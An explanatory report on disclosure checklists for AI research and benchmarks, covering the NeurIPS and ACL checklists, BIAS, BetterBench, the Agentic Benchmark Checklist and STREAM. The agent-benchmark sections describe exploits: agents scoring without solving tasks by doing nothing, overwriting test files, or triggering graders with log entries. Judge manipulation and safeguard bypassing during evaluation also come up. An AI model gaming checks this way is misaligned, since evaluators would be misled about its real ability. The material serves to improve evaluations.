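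Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers so that authors would have to stand by them. ACL conferences have since done so, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines the result for EMNLP 2025, one of the largest. Across 1,809 main-track checklists, authors complied well with the reproducibility items, but more than half dismissed the question about the potential risks of their work. They apparently knew that anyone could read their answers, so publication alone does not make people reflect. Some authors may have been right to dismiss the question, since ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be basic research with no direct application.

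Another remedy is checking the answers before submission. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tried this with volunteers at NeurIPS 2024. They gave GPT-4 the full paper and the author's answer and justification for each of the 15 questions then in use, and the model returned comments and a score. The assistant handled 234 submissions, including repeat versions of the same paper, and showed the results only to the authors.

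Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. They had expected even more beforehand. Inaccuracy was the most common complaint, appearing in 20 of the 52 responses that described a problem, and another 14 were about the assistant being too strict. It flagged between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers on every submission. In one case it treated a thought experiment as a real one and requested details of the setup.

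Of 35 authors who described their planned changes, 14 meant to write better justifications in the checklist, and only 6 meant to add details about experiments, data or computation to the paper. Goldberg and colleagues also compared 40 pairs of first and second submissions. In 39 pairs, authors had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. The trial had no control group, so it is unknown how much of this was due to the assistant. Goldberg and colleagues also showed that a dishonest author could get better scores by having an AI model rewrite the justifications with invented content, without changing the paper.

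A tool of this kind can compare a checklist with a paper, but it cannot check whether the experiments happened as reported. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes this its main criticism of checklists, arguing that the NeurIPS form "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who invented a set of results, including the error bars, could complete the form as easily as an honest researcher.

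One conference has begun to run submitted code to check whether it reproduces a paper's results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes the process. Authors fill in a table with one row for every figure or table of experimental results in the main text, declaring whether the code should reproduce each result fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then checks these declarations by running the code according to the authors' instructions, and drafts a request wherever something needs a fix or an explanation. Approved requests go to the authors, who can respond.

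The objection is therefore correct that a "yes" proves very little unless somebody checks it. It is a weaker argument for abolishing checklists, because an auditor needs a specific statement to test, and it is easier to hold an author responsible for a false answer than for saying nothing. Even a successful audit has limits, because code can reproduce a table without showing that the authors discarded nine other runs.

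### What competition organisers must disclose

Organisers need a different disclosure list from authors because they control the data, the scoring and the rules for everyone else. Medical imaging, where competitions are called challenges, has one of the most developed lists. It came out of a survey that found organisers reported their challenges poorly.

That survey, published by Lena Maier-Hein and colleagues in 2018, covered 150 biomedical image analysis challenges with 549 tasks. For 82% of the tasks, the organisers did not say how they treated missing results, although this can decide the winner. If the ranking averages only the cases that a team submits, the team can raise its rank by leaving out its worst cases. The researchers tried this on 2015 challenges in which algorithms had to outline structures in medical images, and found that about a quarter of the losing algorithms could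 have come first. Rankings also changed with the choice of test cases and the method of combining scores.

In 2020 the group followed up with BIAS, short for Biomedical Image Analysis ChallengeS, a guideline for reporting a challenge. Besides describing the task and the data, organisers should disclose:

- their affiliations, conflicts of interest, funding and sponsors, and whether members of their own institutes may compete
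- who has access to the correct answers for the test cases, and from what date
- the metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
- the ranking method, including the treatment of missing results
- the award policy
- the publication policy, which covers whose results become public, who may be an author of the joint paper and when teams may publish on their own

The item on test answers would have required Epoch AI to disclose OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath solutions.

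MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing, has moved this disclosure to the start of the process. Prospective organisers submit their challenge design on a form based on the BIAS items. The conference publishes accepted designs before the challenge begins, and organisers have to justify and record later changes. The timing matters more than the number of items, because an organiser who chooses a ranking method after seeing the scores can determine who wins, deliberately or not.

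Machine learning conferences vary in how much of this they require. Under the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines, reviewers of competition proposals consider whether the ranking rules and tie-breakers are unambiguous, which data the organisers hold back, and how they will prevent leaks and gaming. The criteria do not include sponsorship. *Call For Competition Proposals*, from the neural networks conference IJCNN, gives organisers at most four pages to cover twelve items, including funding, sponsorship, prizes, the policy on hidden tests and how they will verify winners. At both conferences, proposals go first to the people who select competitions, so a proposal that satisfies them does not by itself inform the public.

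### Disclosure by participants

BIAS places the duty to report on organisers, but participants have information that organisers lack, such as how many versions they tried and what extra data they used. Researchers in language technology, who call their competitions shared tasks, have paid more attention to this gap. The organisers of shared tasks are often colleagues, or even members, of the competing teams.

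Carla Parra Escartín and colleagues set out the ethical problems of shared tasks in 2017. Organisers may compete in their own task or know the data better than other participants, and teams may describe their systems too vaguely for others to replicate them. The group proposed that organisers and teams disclose more. In 2021 they reported a survey of the field with 175 responses and turned the concerns it raised into a checklist. Organisers can use it to settle in advance who may take part, what participants must disclose about their systems and how to present the results. The checklist is voluntary, and it is deliberately flexible because shared tasks differ. This makes it easier to adopt than the MICCAI process, but organisers can also ignore it more easily.

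*Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) suggests that organisers send every team a fact sheet as the competition closes, with questions about its methods, computing resources and time spent. Organisers can make the release of code a condition for prizes, but they have little power to make other teams release theirs.

Fact sheets cannot capture everything, so Marot and colleagues also advise organisers to follow forums and blogs. In one competition, a contestant set up a program that resubmitted slightly altered entries five times a day, the maximum allowed, and kept the luckiest score. The contestant ranked first on the public leaderboard as a result, but seventh on the private test data. The same best-of-many effect occurs at Chatbot Arena, but here the organisers had a hidden test to correct it. They learned the cause only because someone found the contestant's blog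 through a web search.

### A finished competition checked against a list

The AssetOpsBench challenge, an industrial maintenance competition held with the CODS 2025 data science conference, shows what a checklist can reveal after the event. Teams improved AI agents that use sensor data and maintenance records to answer questions about equipment such as chillers. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) reviewed the registration forms, submission logs and scores in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*. Of the 149 registered teams, 11 completed both the planning and execution tracks and received a final rank.

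The organisers calculated each team's score for a track *t*, and then its final score *F*, as

$$C_t = 0.6\,S_t^{\text{pub}} + 0.3\,S_t^{\text{priv}} + 0.1\,\tau_t, \qquad F = 0.4\,C_{\text{plan}} + 0.6\,C_{\text{exec}}$$

where S^pub is the score on 11 tasks that fed the public leaderboard, S^priv is the score on 11 hidden tasks, and τ is a measure of semantic match. The weights suggest that τ counts for a tenth of the result. But the first two scores run from 0 to 100 and τ runs from 0 to 1, so it never added more than 0.05 points to a track.

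The mistake affected first place. Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.002 points, ahead of WaterLevel with 56.775. If the organisers had put τ on the same scale as the other scores, WaterLevel would have won by 0.126 points. Equal weights for the two tracks would also have reversed the order, with WaterLevel on 57.32 and Smart Maintenance Crew on 56.92. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weight and scale, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. This shows how close the top teams were, but it doesn't estimate the chance that the right team won, because the 80 combinations are not equally sensible.

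Another weakness of the public score is that it made up 60% of each track's result without evidence that it predicted performance on new tasks. In the execution track, its correlation with the hidden score was −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores carried no information about hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to establish that. A 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, which is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

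After the competition, Hao Wang and colleagues published a list of ten minimum requirements for trustworthy tests of AI agents. Patel and colleagues checked their competition against the list and judged that it met six items, including keeping the agents separate from the scoring software, keeping the answers secret and protecting against tampering. They judged that it partly met two others. The organisers had given the AI judge a structured form for its scores but had not tested whether a hostile entry could manipulate the judge, and they had not documented whether agents could alter the files in their environment. Both gaps concerned the robustness of the scoring, the part of the list meant to catch faults like the error with τ.

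Patel and colleagues present the result as independent validation of most of their design. The list was independent, since it appeared too late for them to build the competition around it, but they marked their own competition against it. The two gaps are therefore more persuasive than the six passes, because organisers have little motive to invent faults in a ranking they have already used to give awards.

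The case also shows the limits of disclosing a ranking method, as BIAS requires. To spot the error, a reader would need both the formula above and the component scores, which the organisers recorded in their ranking spreadsheet. Even to count each team's attempts, the organisers had to match accounts to teams by hand, because 78 of the 149 teams had registered several usernames.

Patel and colleagues advise future organisers to go through such a list before they publish results. To catch the scoring error, it would have been enough to raise τ from its lowest value to its highest and check whether the track score moved by ten points. In this competition, the score would have moved by a tenth of a point.

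## BetterBench and other checklists for benchmark developers

Conferences review a benchmark paper once, before publication, but people may use the benchmark for years. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) lists 46 good practices for the whole life of a benchmark and scores 24 well-known benchmarks against them. Later checklists cover tests of AI agents, which act over many steps. These tests are harder to score than question-and-answer tests.

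### How BetterBench derived and scored its criteria

The BetterBench team reviewed research on benchmarking, including work on transistors, environmental quality and bioinformatics. They also interviewed more than 20 policymakers, AI researchers, benchmark developers, model developers and model users. They used this research to divide a benchmark's life into five stages. A practice became a criterion only if benchmark developers controlled it, the team and the interviewees agreed on it, and outsiders could check it. These conditions excluded some important qualities, such as how well a benchmark resists attempts to raise scores without improving ability.

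| Stage | Criteria | Examples of disclosure duties | Examples of other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Define the ability tested; explain how to interpret scores; report human and random performance | Involve experts in the field; vary the wording of prompts |
| Implementation | 10 | Release the evaluation code and a script that reproduces the published results | Support models that users can reach only through a company's service; mark or encrypt test files to limit contamination |
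| Documentation | 19 | Describe data sources, annotation and limitations; report statistical significance | Get the paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue |
| Maintenance | 3 | Name a contact person | Check the code every year; respond to users within three months |
| Retirement | 0 | None | None |

BetterBench has no criteria for retirement because most of the 24 benchmarks it assessed were still in use, and nobody could know whether their developers would retire them properly. Reuel and colleagues still advise developers to announce their plans to retire a benchmark, archive its data and code, and mark it as retired.

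By a rough count, two-thirds of the criteria are disclosure requirements, which a developer can meet by writing something down or releasing it. None of the 46 covers who paid for the benchmark or which companies saw the questions in advance, so a benchmark could meet them all without disclosing an arrangement like the one between Epoch AI and OpenAI.

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for acknowledging the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. For example, a human baseline earns 10 points if the developers report it, and 15 if they also explain how they obtained it. At least two members of the team scored each benchmark and agreed on the result. The design score is the mean of the design criteria, and a usability score combines the next three stages:

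$$S_U = \frac{\sum_k n_k\, s_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here k is the stage (implementation, documentation or maintenance), s_k is its mean score, and n_k is the number of its criteria that apply. The formula gives every criterion equal weight, so when all of them apply, documentation makes up 59% of the usability score and maintenance only 9%. Reuel and colleagues consider a mean of 10 or more reasonably good.

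### The minimum checklist and its release requirements

The team also turned the criteria into a checklist that developers complete before they release a benchmark. It uses the same answer format as the NeurIPS checklist, and BetterBench suggests justifications of about one sentence, with page numbers. Developers who want their benchmark listed in the public database must submit the completed checklist.

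The checklist printed in the paper has 40 items:

- **Design (14 items):** the same points as the design criteria, including the ability tested, the choice of metric, and human and random performance.
- **Implementation (11 items):** access to code and data, support for different kinds of model, protection against contamination, a script to replicate results, statistical significance, content warnings, an automatic check that the code runs, and rules for users.
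- **Documentation (12 items):** installation files, a quick-start guide, code comments and documentation, peer review, how the developers built the benchmark and collected the data, the tasks, the metric, value judgements, limitations and the licence.
- **Maintenance (3 items):** a recent check of the code, a feedback channel and a contact person.

The six criteria missing from the checklist all concern the dataset: a permanent identifier, standard metadata, a standard documentation format, and accounts of how the developers processed the data, how they annotated it and how representative it is. A developer who relies on the checklist alone could leave out details that the full assessment covers.

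The totals also differ between versions of the work. The abstract of *BetterBench* in the conference proceedings gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same team, lists 11 implementation criteria instead of 10, but its total is still 46.

The checklist comes with two release requirements. Developers must acknowledge that it is a minimum quality assurance and not sufficient for a high-quality benchmark. They must not try to game the assessment, for instance by changing the date of the last code check without checking the code. Both requirements rely on developers' honesty, and the paper sets no penalty for breaking them.

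### What the 24 benchmarks scored

Sixteen of the benchmarks test foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The other eight test more specialised systems, such as those that classify medical images or learn to play games.

| Benchmarks | Mean design score | Mean implementation score | Mean documentation score | Mean maintenance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
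| Foundation models (16) | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Other systems (8) | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| All 24 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |

MMLU, a general knowledge test, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while GPQA, a science test, scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both without mentioning this difference in quality. However, 32 of the 46 criteria concern implementation, documentation and maintenance, so MMLU's low score is weak evidence about the quality of its questions.

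For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither ran the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, four had a script that reproduced only some of them, and three had a script that reproduced them all.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their mean design or usability scores, although with only eight benchmarks in one group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Benchmarks with higher design scores tended to have higher usability scores (a correlation of 0.69).

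The BetterBench team promised to keep the assessments up to date online. Its website has a database where users can see a detailed breakdown of each benchmark's score, and developers can submit new benchmarks or request a re-assessment. But the front page lists no revised findings and still gives the original totals of 46 criteria and 24 benchmarks. It also reports "statistically significant quality differences within and across both categories", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding of no significant difference between the two groups.

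### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

An AI agent may edit files, browse websites or change a database, so evaluators have to judge the resulting state instead of comparing an answer with a key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for benchmarks that test agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They based it on their own experience, known faults in such benchmarks, and a study of 17 benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025.

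The checklist has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring method accepts a result if and only if the agent really succeeded. The third part, reporting, covers flaws that developers cannot fully remove, such as errors by an AI judge. The table shows how many of ten benchmarks met each of the 13 reporting items, counted from the individual assessments by Zhu and colleagues.

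| What developers should report or release | Benchmarks that met the item |
|---|---|
| At least part of the benchmark as open source | 10 |
| An open-source harness | 9 |
| Measures against contamination, such as a private test set | 3 |
| Plans to update the tasks | 1 |
| How the tasks relate to the ability of interest | 10 |
| Whether the benchmark tests a model or a whole agent | 10 |
| Steps taken to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 |
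| The likely effects of remaining flaws, in words | 6 |
| The size of those effects, in numbers | 3 |
| Statistical significance, such as confidence intervals | 1 |
| How to interpret results in view of the flaws | 2 |
| A non-AI baseline, such as human experts | 6 |
| The score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing | 1 |

None of the ten benchmarks met every item. MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, came closest with 12 items and was the only one to report statistical significance. SWE-bench Verified met four. Some of the points mean little, because benchmarks in which Zhu and colleagues found no flaws automatically got the points for discussing flaws.

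Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to measure the effects of several flaws:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible by design, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
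| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | The benchmark overstates correctness by about 31 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | 13 of 46 tasks no longer work, and one agent's score is 28 points too low |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | The benchmark overstates performance by 1.4–5.2% |

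The τ-bench result is the most striking, because an agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the same airline tasks. Reporting a trivial agent's score, the last item in the reporting list, would have exposed the flaw, but the τ-bench paper did not do so. These figures describe the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and later versions may have fixed the faults. UIUC Kang Lab's *Contribute to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist* invites outsiders to submit new assessments, and exploits with fixes.

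### A worked example of reporting flaws in numbers

To show what full reporting would look like, Zhu and colleagues wrote a sample report for BIRD, a benchmark in which systems translate questions into database queries. BIRD's own paper met only six of the 13 items. The sample report discloses that 11.65% of the reference queries in a checked sample were wrong, and then adjusts each system's score for these errors:

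$$\mu = e + (1 - 2e)\,p_0$$

Here p₀ is the measured success rate, e is the share of wrong reference queries, and μ is the estimated true success rate. For the top system, p₀ = 0.749 and e = 0.1165 give a μ of about 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.8% to 71.4%. Because this interval overlaps with those of other systems, the sample report lists the top system's possible rank as 1st to 13th. That range is probably too wide, because a paired comparison of the kind Miller recommends would usually separate the systems better.

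The adjustment also assumes that a wrong reference query reverses the verdict, so that every pass on such a question is really a failure and every failure is really a pass. This is doubtful, because a system that writes a bad query will usually fail whether or not the reference is correct. For the weakest system, the formula raises a measured 6.3% to about 16%, which is hard to believe.

If instead a wrong reference makes correct answers fail but almost never lets incorrect ones pass, the top system's true rate would be about 0.749 / (1 − 0.1165), or 85%. The correction would then raise its score rather than lower it. A developer who reports such an adjustment should disclose the assumption behind it as well as the error rate.

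### The May 2026 audit of twelve benchmark papers

The first two checklists assess benchmarks, but readers also need to know how evaluators ran them. Mahdi Naser Moghadasi and Faezeh Ghaderi became interested in this problem when they found two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the two researchers still could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

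Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on five fields:

- **Benchmark identity:** the version, the set of tasks and the version of the grader.
- **Harness specification:** the scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact software environment.
- **Inference settings:** the model, sampling method, number of attempts and date of the run.
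- **Cost:** the tokens (units of text that the model processes), time or money spent on the run.
- **Failure breakdown:** the number of failures of each type, linked to tasks.

Each field scores 1 if the paper discloses it fully, 0.5 if partially and 0 if not at all. The overall score is the mean score of the fields that apply.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
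| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent benchmarks scored between 0.20 (SWE-bench and GAIA) and 0.70 (AgentBench). None received full marks for the harness, mainly because none identified its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the environment's contents. Some gave a version label instead, but a developer can later attach the same label to different software.

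The audit found that no agent paper disclosed the resources used to run the models on the tasks. AgentBench came closest, giving the approximate number of model calls but not the tokens, time or money used. Reporting these resources would help readers judge how many attempts produced a score.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, pulls down the agent average. But by their own figures, removing that field would lower the average slightly, to 0.36. The gap between static and agent papers comes from the other fields, and part of the gap in the cost field reflects uneven scoring. MBPP, a static programming test, received full marks for reporting the computation and carbon emissions of training, whereas SWE-bench received zero even though its paper also reported training computation. If MBPP had received zero too, the static average would be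 0.59, still well above the agent average.

A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor might change two or three of the field scores. Changing three scores by half a point each would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so this limitation alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The choice of papers and sources is a bigger concern. Twelve famous papers are not a representative sample. The auditor also scored OSWorld and MLE-bench from their abstracts and code repositories because the web versions of the papers did not load properly, so the finding that no agent paper disclosed cost is less certain for these two. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of results may disclose more about their scaffolds.

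### Whether developers can pass without improving the benchmark

The box-ticking objection applies to these lists too. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could game BetterBench by choosing easy criteria, since all criteria carry equal weight. Raising one criterion from 0 to 15 adds about a third of a point to an average over 46 criteria. Fourteen such increases would raise a benchmark's score from 5.5, which is MMLU's score, to just over 10, and developers could make many of them by adding documentation, without changing any questions.

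Reuel and colleagues reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. This is probably true, but users usually have to choose between benchmarks that meet different criteria, and the total score can favour a well-documented test with wrong answers over a poorly documented one with correct answers. BetterBench covers how developers document their checks on the data but not whether the answers are right, so even an error rate like FrontierMath's 42% would not directly lower the score. Reuel and colleagues also leave construct validity to experts in each field.

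Like the AssetOpsBench organisers, the team assessed its own work, and its answers show how easily an author can tick a box. It answered "yes" to documenting value judgements but gave no justification, and "yes" to having an automatic check of the code that it had not yet released.

Zhu and colleagues have better evidence that a checklist can improve a benchmark. They applied theirs to CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites, which Zhu had also led. For one type of attack, the scoring program looked for a "sleep" command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it. Another flaw let agents reach a server without carrying out the attack that was supposed to be necessary. Fixing the flaws reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. However, this is a single case, and Zhu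 and colleagues had a strong incentive to apply their own checklist thoroughly.

Even this checklist can miss a serious flaw. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent on τ-bench as their main example of poor task validity, yet their detailed assessment gives τ-bench a pass on all ten task validity items. They caught the problem under outcome validity instead, so a reader who looked only at the task validity score would have thought the tasks were sound.

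Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi avoid part of the objection by presenting their score as a measure of disclosure, not quality. They accept that a paper could score 1.0 even if its model was contaminated or its benchmark was unsuitable. They also prefer to have the harness record the details of each run automatically, rather than rely on authors to fill in a form. This makes omissions less likely, but their checking program verifies only the record's format and would accept an absurd temperature setting of 999.

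The objection becomes more serious if a score has consequences. Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof of compliance, which would give developers a strong reason to collect easy points. Regulators could instead require specific results, such as the error rate in a checked sample of answers, the variation between repeated runs and the score of a trivial agent. Developers cannot honestly report these results without running the checks. For τ-bench, a single run with an agent that did nothing would have exposed the problem.

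## STREAM: reporting tests for chemical and biological capabilities

The checklists for benchmark developers are mainly meant to prevent scores that are too high. When AI companies test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, a score that is too low is more dangerous, because it could lead a company to release the model with too few safeguards.

Companies run these tests because expert knowledge has been one of the obstacles to making chemical and biological weapons, and a beginner might overcome it by using a model to learn difficult laboratory techniques. Many companies' safety policies require stricter safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Laws in the European Union, California and New York also require some developers to test their models or report the results.

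A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. If the model refused half the questions, or lacked tools that a real user would have, the score shows little about what a determined person could get the model to do. A high score is ambiguous too, since a model that chooses the right answer to a question about laboratory work may not be able to guide a novice through it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations as scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the test measured and which claims that supports. Readers need more than the score to answer those questions.

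### Scope and grading

STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, sets out 28 reporting criteria. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025. The three lead authors each independently expanded a checklist that team member Luca Righetti had written in 2024. They merged their drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tried a near-final version on two model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

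Version 1 applies to benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It does not fully cover uplift studies or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful behaviour. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies.

Graders count only what the model report contains. An AI developer gets no credit for human scores that a benchmark's designers published in their own paper unless the report repeats them. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place. The rule is strict, but copying a few numbers takes little effort.

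Each criterion lists minimum items and further items for full credit. A report earns 1 point if it contains all the minimum items and all or most of the others, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum items, and 0 if it lacks any minimum item. For criterion 4(ii), the minimum is a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty scores 0.

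Not all 28 criteria apply to every test. Criteria 2(iv-a) to 2(iv-c) are for tests graded by people, and 2(v-a) to 2(v-c) are for tests graded by an AI model. A multiple-choice test needs neither set. Criteria 5(i-a) to 5(i-c) apply if the report includes a human baseline, and 5(ii-a) and 5(ii-b) apply if it does not. This usually leaves 19 to 23 criteria for a single test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

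### Threat relevance and test construction

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1(i) Purpose | The type of actor, type of misuse and AI capabilities of concern, with enough context to link the test to a threat | The specific threat and capability for this test, why the test is a good measure, and its major limitations |
| 1(ii) Strength of evidence | Whether the test could show that the model has or lacks the capability, or that the test plays no part in the risk assessment | The score thresholds, the reasons for them and when the developer set them |
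| 1(iii) Example | One test item and answer, with sensitive parts removed | Whether the item is typical of the test |
| 2(i) Size | Number of items used | If the developer used only part of a test, its full size and how the developer chose the items |
| 2(ii) Format | Type of answer required | Scoring details needed to repeat the test, and any departure from an outside designer's recommended method, with reasons |
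| 2(iii) Answer key | The designers' affiliation and, for in-house or modified tests, the qualifications of those who wrote the key | Quality checks, and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
| 2(iv-a) Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number, recruitment and training |
| 2(iv-b) Human grading process | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
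| 2(iv-c) Human agreement | A statement about how far graders agreed | A suitable statistic, or a reason for not giving one |
| 2(v-a) AI grader | The model used | Any modifications to it |
| 2(v-b) AI grading process | Instructions, and how the model judged answers | An example prompt, and how the developer combined repeated grades |
| 2(v-c) AI grader's accuracy | Whether the developer checked it against people or another model | A statistic for agreement, or a reason for not checking |

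The thresholds in criterion 1(ii) determine what readers can conclude from a score. A test that is easier than the real task can rule a capability out, since a model that fails the easy version would presumably fail the hard one, but passing it proves much less. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, while a higher score only means that the developer should test further. It also matters when the threshold was set, because a company that chooses it after seeing the result can always put it just above the model's score.

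The grading criteria matter because faulty grading can hide or exaggerate a dangerous capability. A marking scheme that rejects correct answers in unexpected units makes a model look less capable than it is. AI graders also have biases, and some give higher marks to models from their own family. Readers can account for this only if they know which model did the grading.

### Elicitation and performance

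| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3(i) Model version | Which tested versions, if any, match the released model, and which had the full safeguards | If the developer did not test the released model, an estimate of how its capabilities differ |
| 3(ii) Safeguards | The safeguards in use, and whether testers tried to bypass them or used a version without them | The safeguards on each version, the effort spent on bypassing them and the effect of refusals |
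| 3(iii) Elicitation | Prompting, sampling method, tools, scaffold and any extra training for the test | How testers designed the prompts, with examples, limits on time or computation, settings such as temperature, and details of any extra training |
| 4(i) Score | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The figure in text, a table or a labelled graph, with a reason if it is not the mean or something similar |
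| 4(ii) Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| 4(iii) Other conditions | Whether the developer also ran the test under substantially different conditions, and the results | Whether the published score is the highest obtained, and whether the developer checked for contamination |

Removing a model's safeguards does not always reveal its full ability. On two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. The extra training that stops a model from refusing may also damage its other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

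For full credit on criterion 4(iii), a developer must state whether the published figure is the highest it obtained, because it could run a test under several conditions and publish an unimpressive result. This is the reverse of the concern about Chatbot Arena, where providers could publish their luckiest score. For open-ended tests, McCaslin and colleagues also expect the maximum to be informative alongside the mean, because a single dangerous answer can matter even if the model's typical answers are harmless.

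### Baselines and interpretation

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5(i-a) Human participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment, and any likely bias from it |
| 5(i-b) Human score | A suitable summary | Its uncertainty, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| 5(i-c) Human test conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent and any problems |
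| 5(ii-a) Reason for no human baseline | Why it would be impractical or uninformative | Evidence for that reason |
| 5(ii-b) Alternative comparison | Earlier models' scores, expert judgement or another reference point | Why the comparison is useful, and its main uncertainties |
| 6(i) Conclusion | The model's level of capability or risk, and the effect on the developer's decisions | Which tests counted most, and what other evidence the developer used |
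| 6(ii) Contrary evidence | Which results would have changed the conclusion, especially towards higher risk | Whether the developer recorded this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party |
| 6(iii) Forecast | Likely improvement within 3–6 months, plus 12–24 months for open models, and what it means for risk | Reasons, and when a model in the family might reach the next threshold |
| 6(iv) Time for review | Some indication of how long the safety team had before release | An approximate figure |
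| 6(v) Disagreement | Whether notable doubts or disagreements arose | What they were, and how the developer handled them |

If the experts in a human baseline were tired, badly paid or short of time, their score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by weak elicitation. Comparing a model only with earlier models can also mislead, because each release may seem a small step up from the last even after the series has passed the level at which experts would worry.

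Some of these criteria reward developers for disclosing poor practice. A developer that gave its safety team one day to study the results gets full credit under 6(iv) for saying so, and one that never checked its AI grader can get full credit under 2(v-c) by explaining why. A badly run test can therefore get a perfect STREAM score, although the prospect of publishing that its team had only one day may lead a company to allow two weeks instead.

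McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent box-ticking by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, the standard covers the question-writers' qualifications and the checks on the answer key, rather than requiring an account of how the developer made the test. These requirements are harder to satisfy with a general statement, although an outsider still cannot verify what the developer reports.

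### Attestation for details that are unsafe to publish

Under STREAM, a developer may leave out details that could help an attacker, such as a method for getting past a safeguard. The developer must show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and confirm in the report that it has done so. That party then provides an attestation, and graders treat the details as if the developer had published them.

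Removing the sensitive parts of a test question is often enough, provided the remaining text shows how complex the task is. For elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues want the third party to attest that the work was rigorous, which requires judging its quality. An institute could truthfully confirm that it had seen a company's prompts even if it thought they were poor. Readers therefore need the wording of the attestation as well as the name of the organisation that made it.

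The same exemption covers proprietary methods, which makes the exemption easier to misuse. Readers cannot tell whether a company withheld its prompts because they were dangerous, commercially valuable or embarrassing, so they depend on the third party having the expertise to judge the reason and the freedom to object.

Companies have begun to use outside evaluators in a similar way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators access to this information so that they can share evidence and conclusions about the risks. One evaluator, the nonprofit METR, now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic lists expertise and independence among the qualities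 evaluators need, and rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess.

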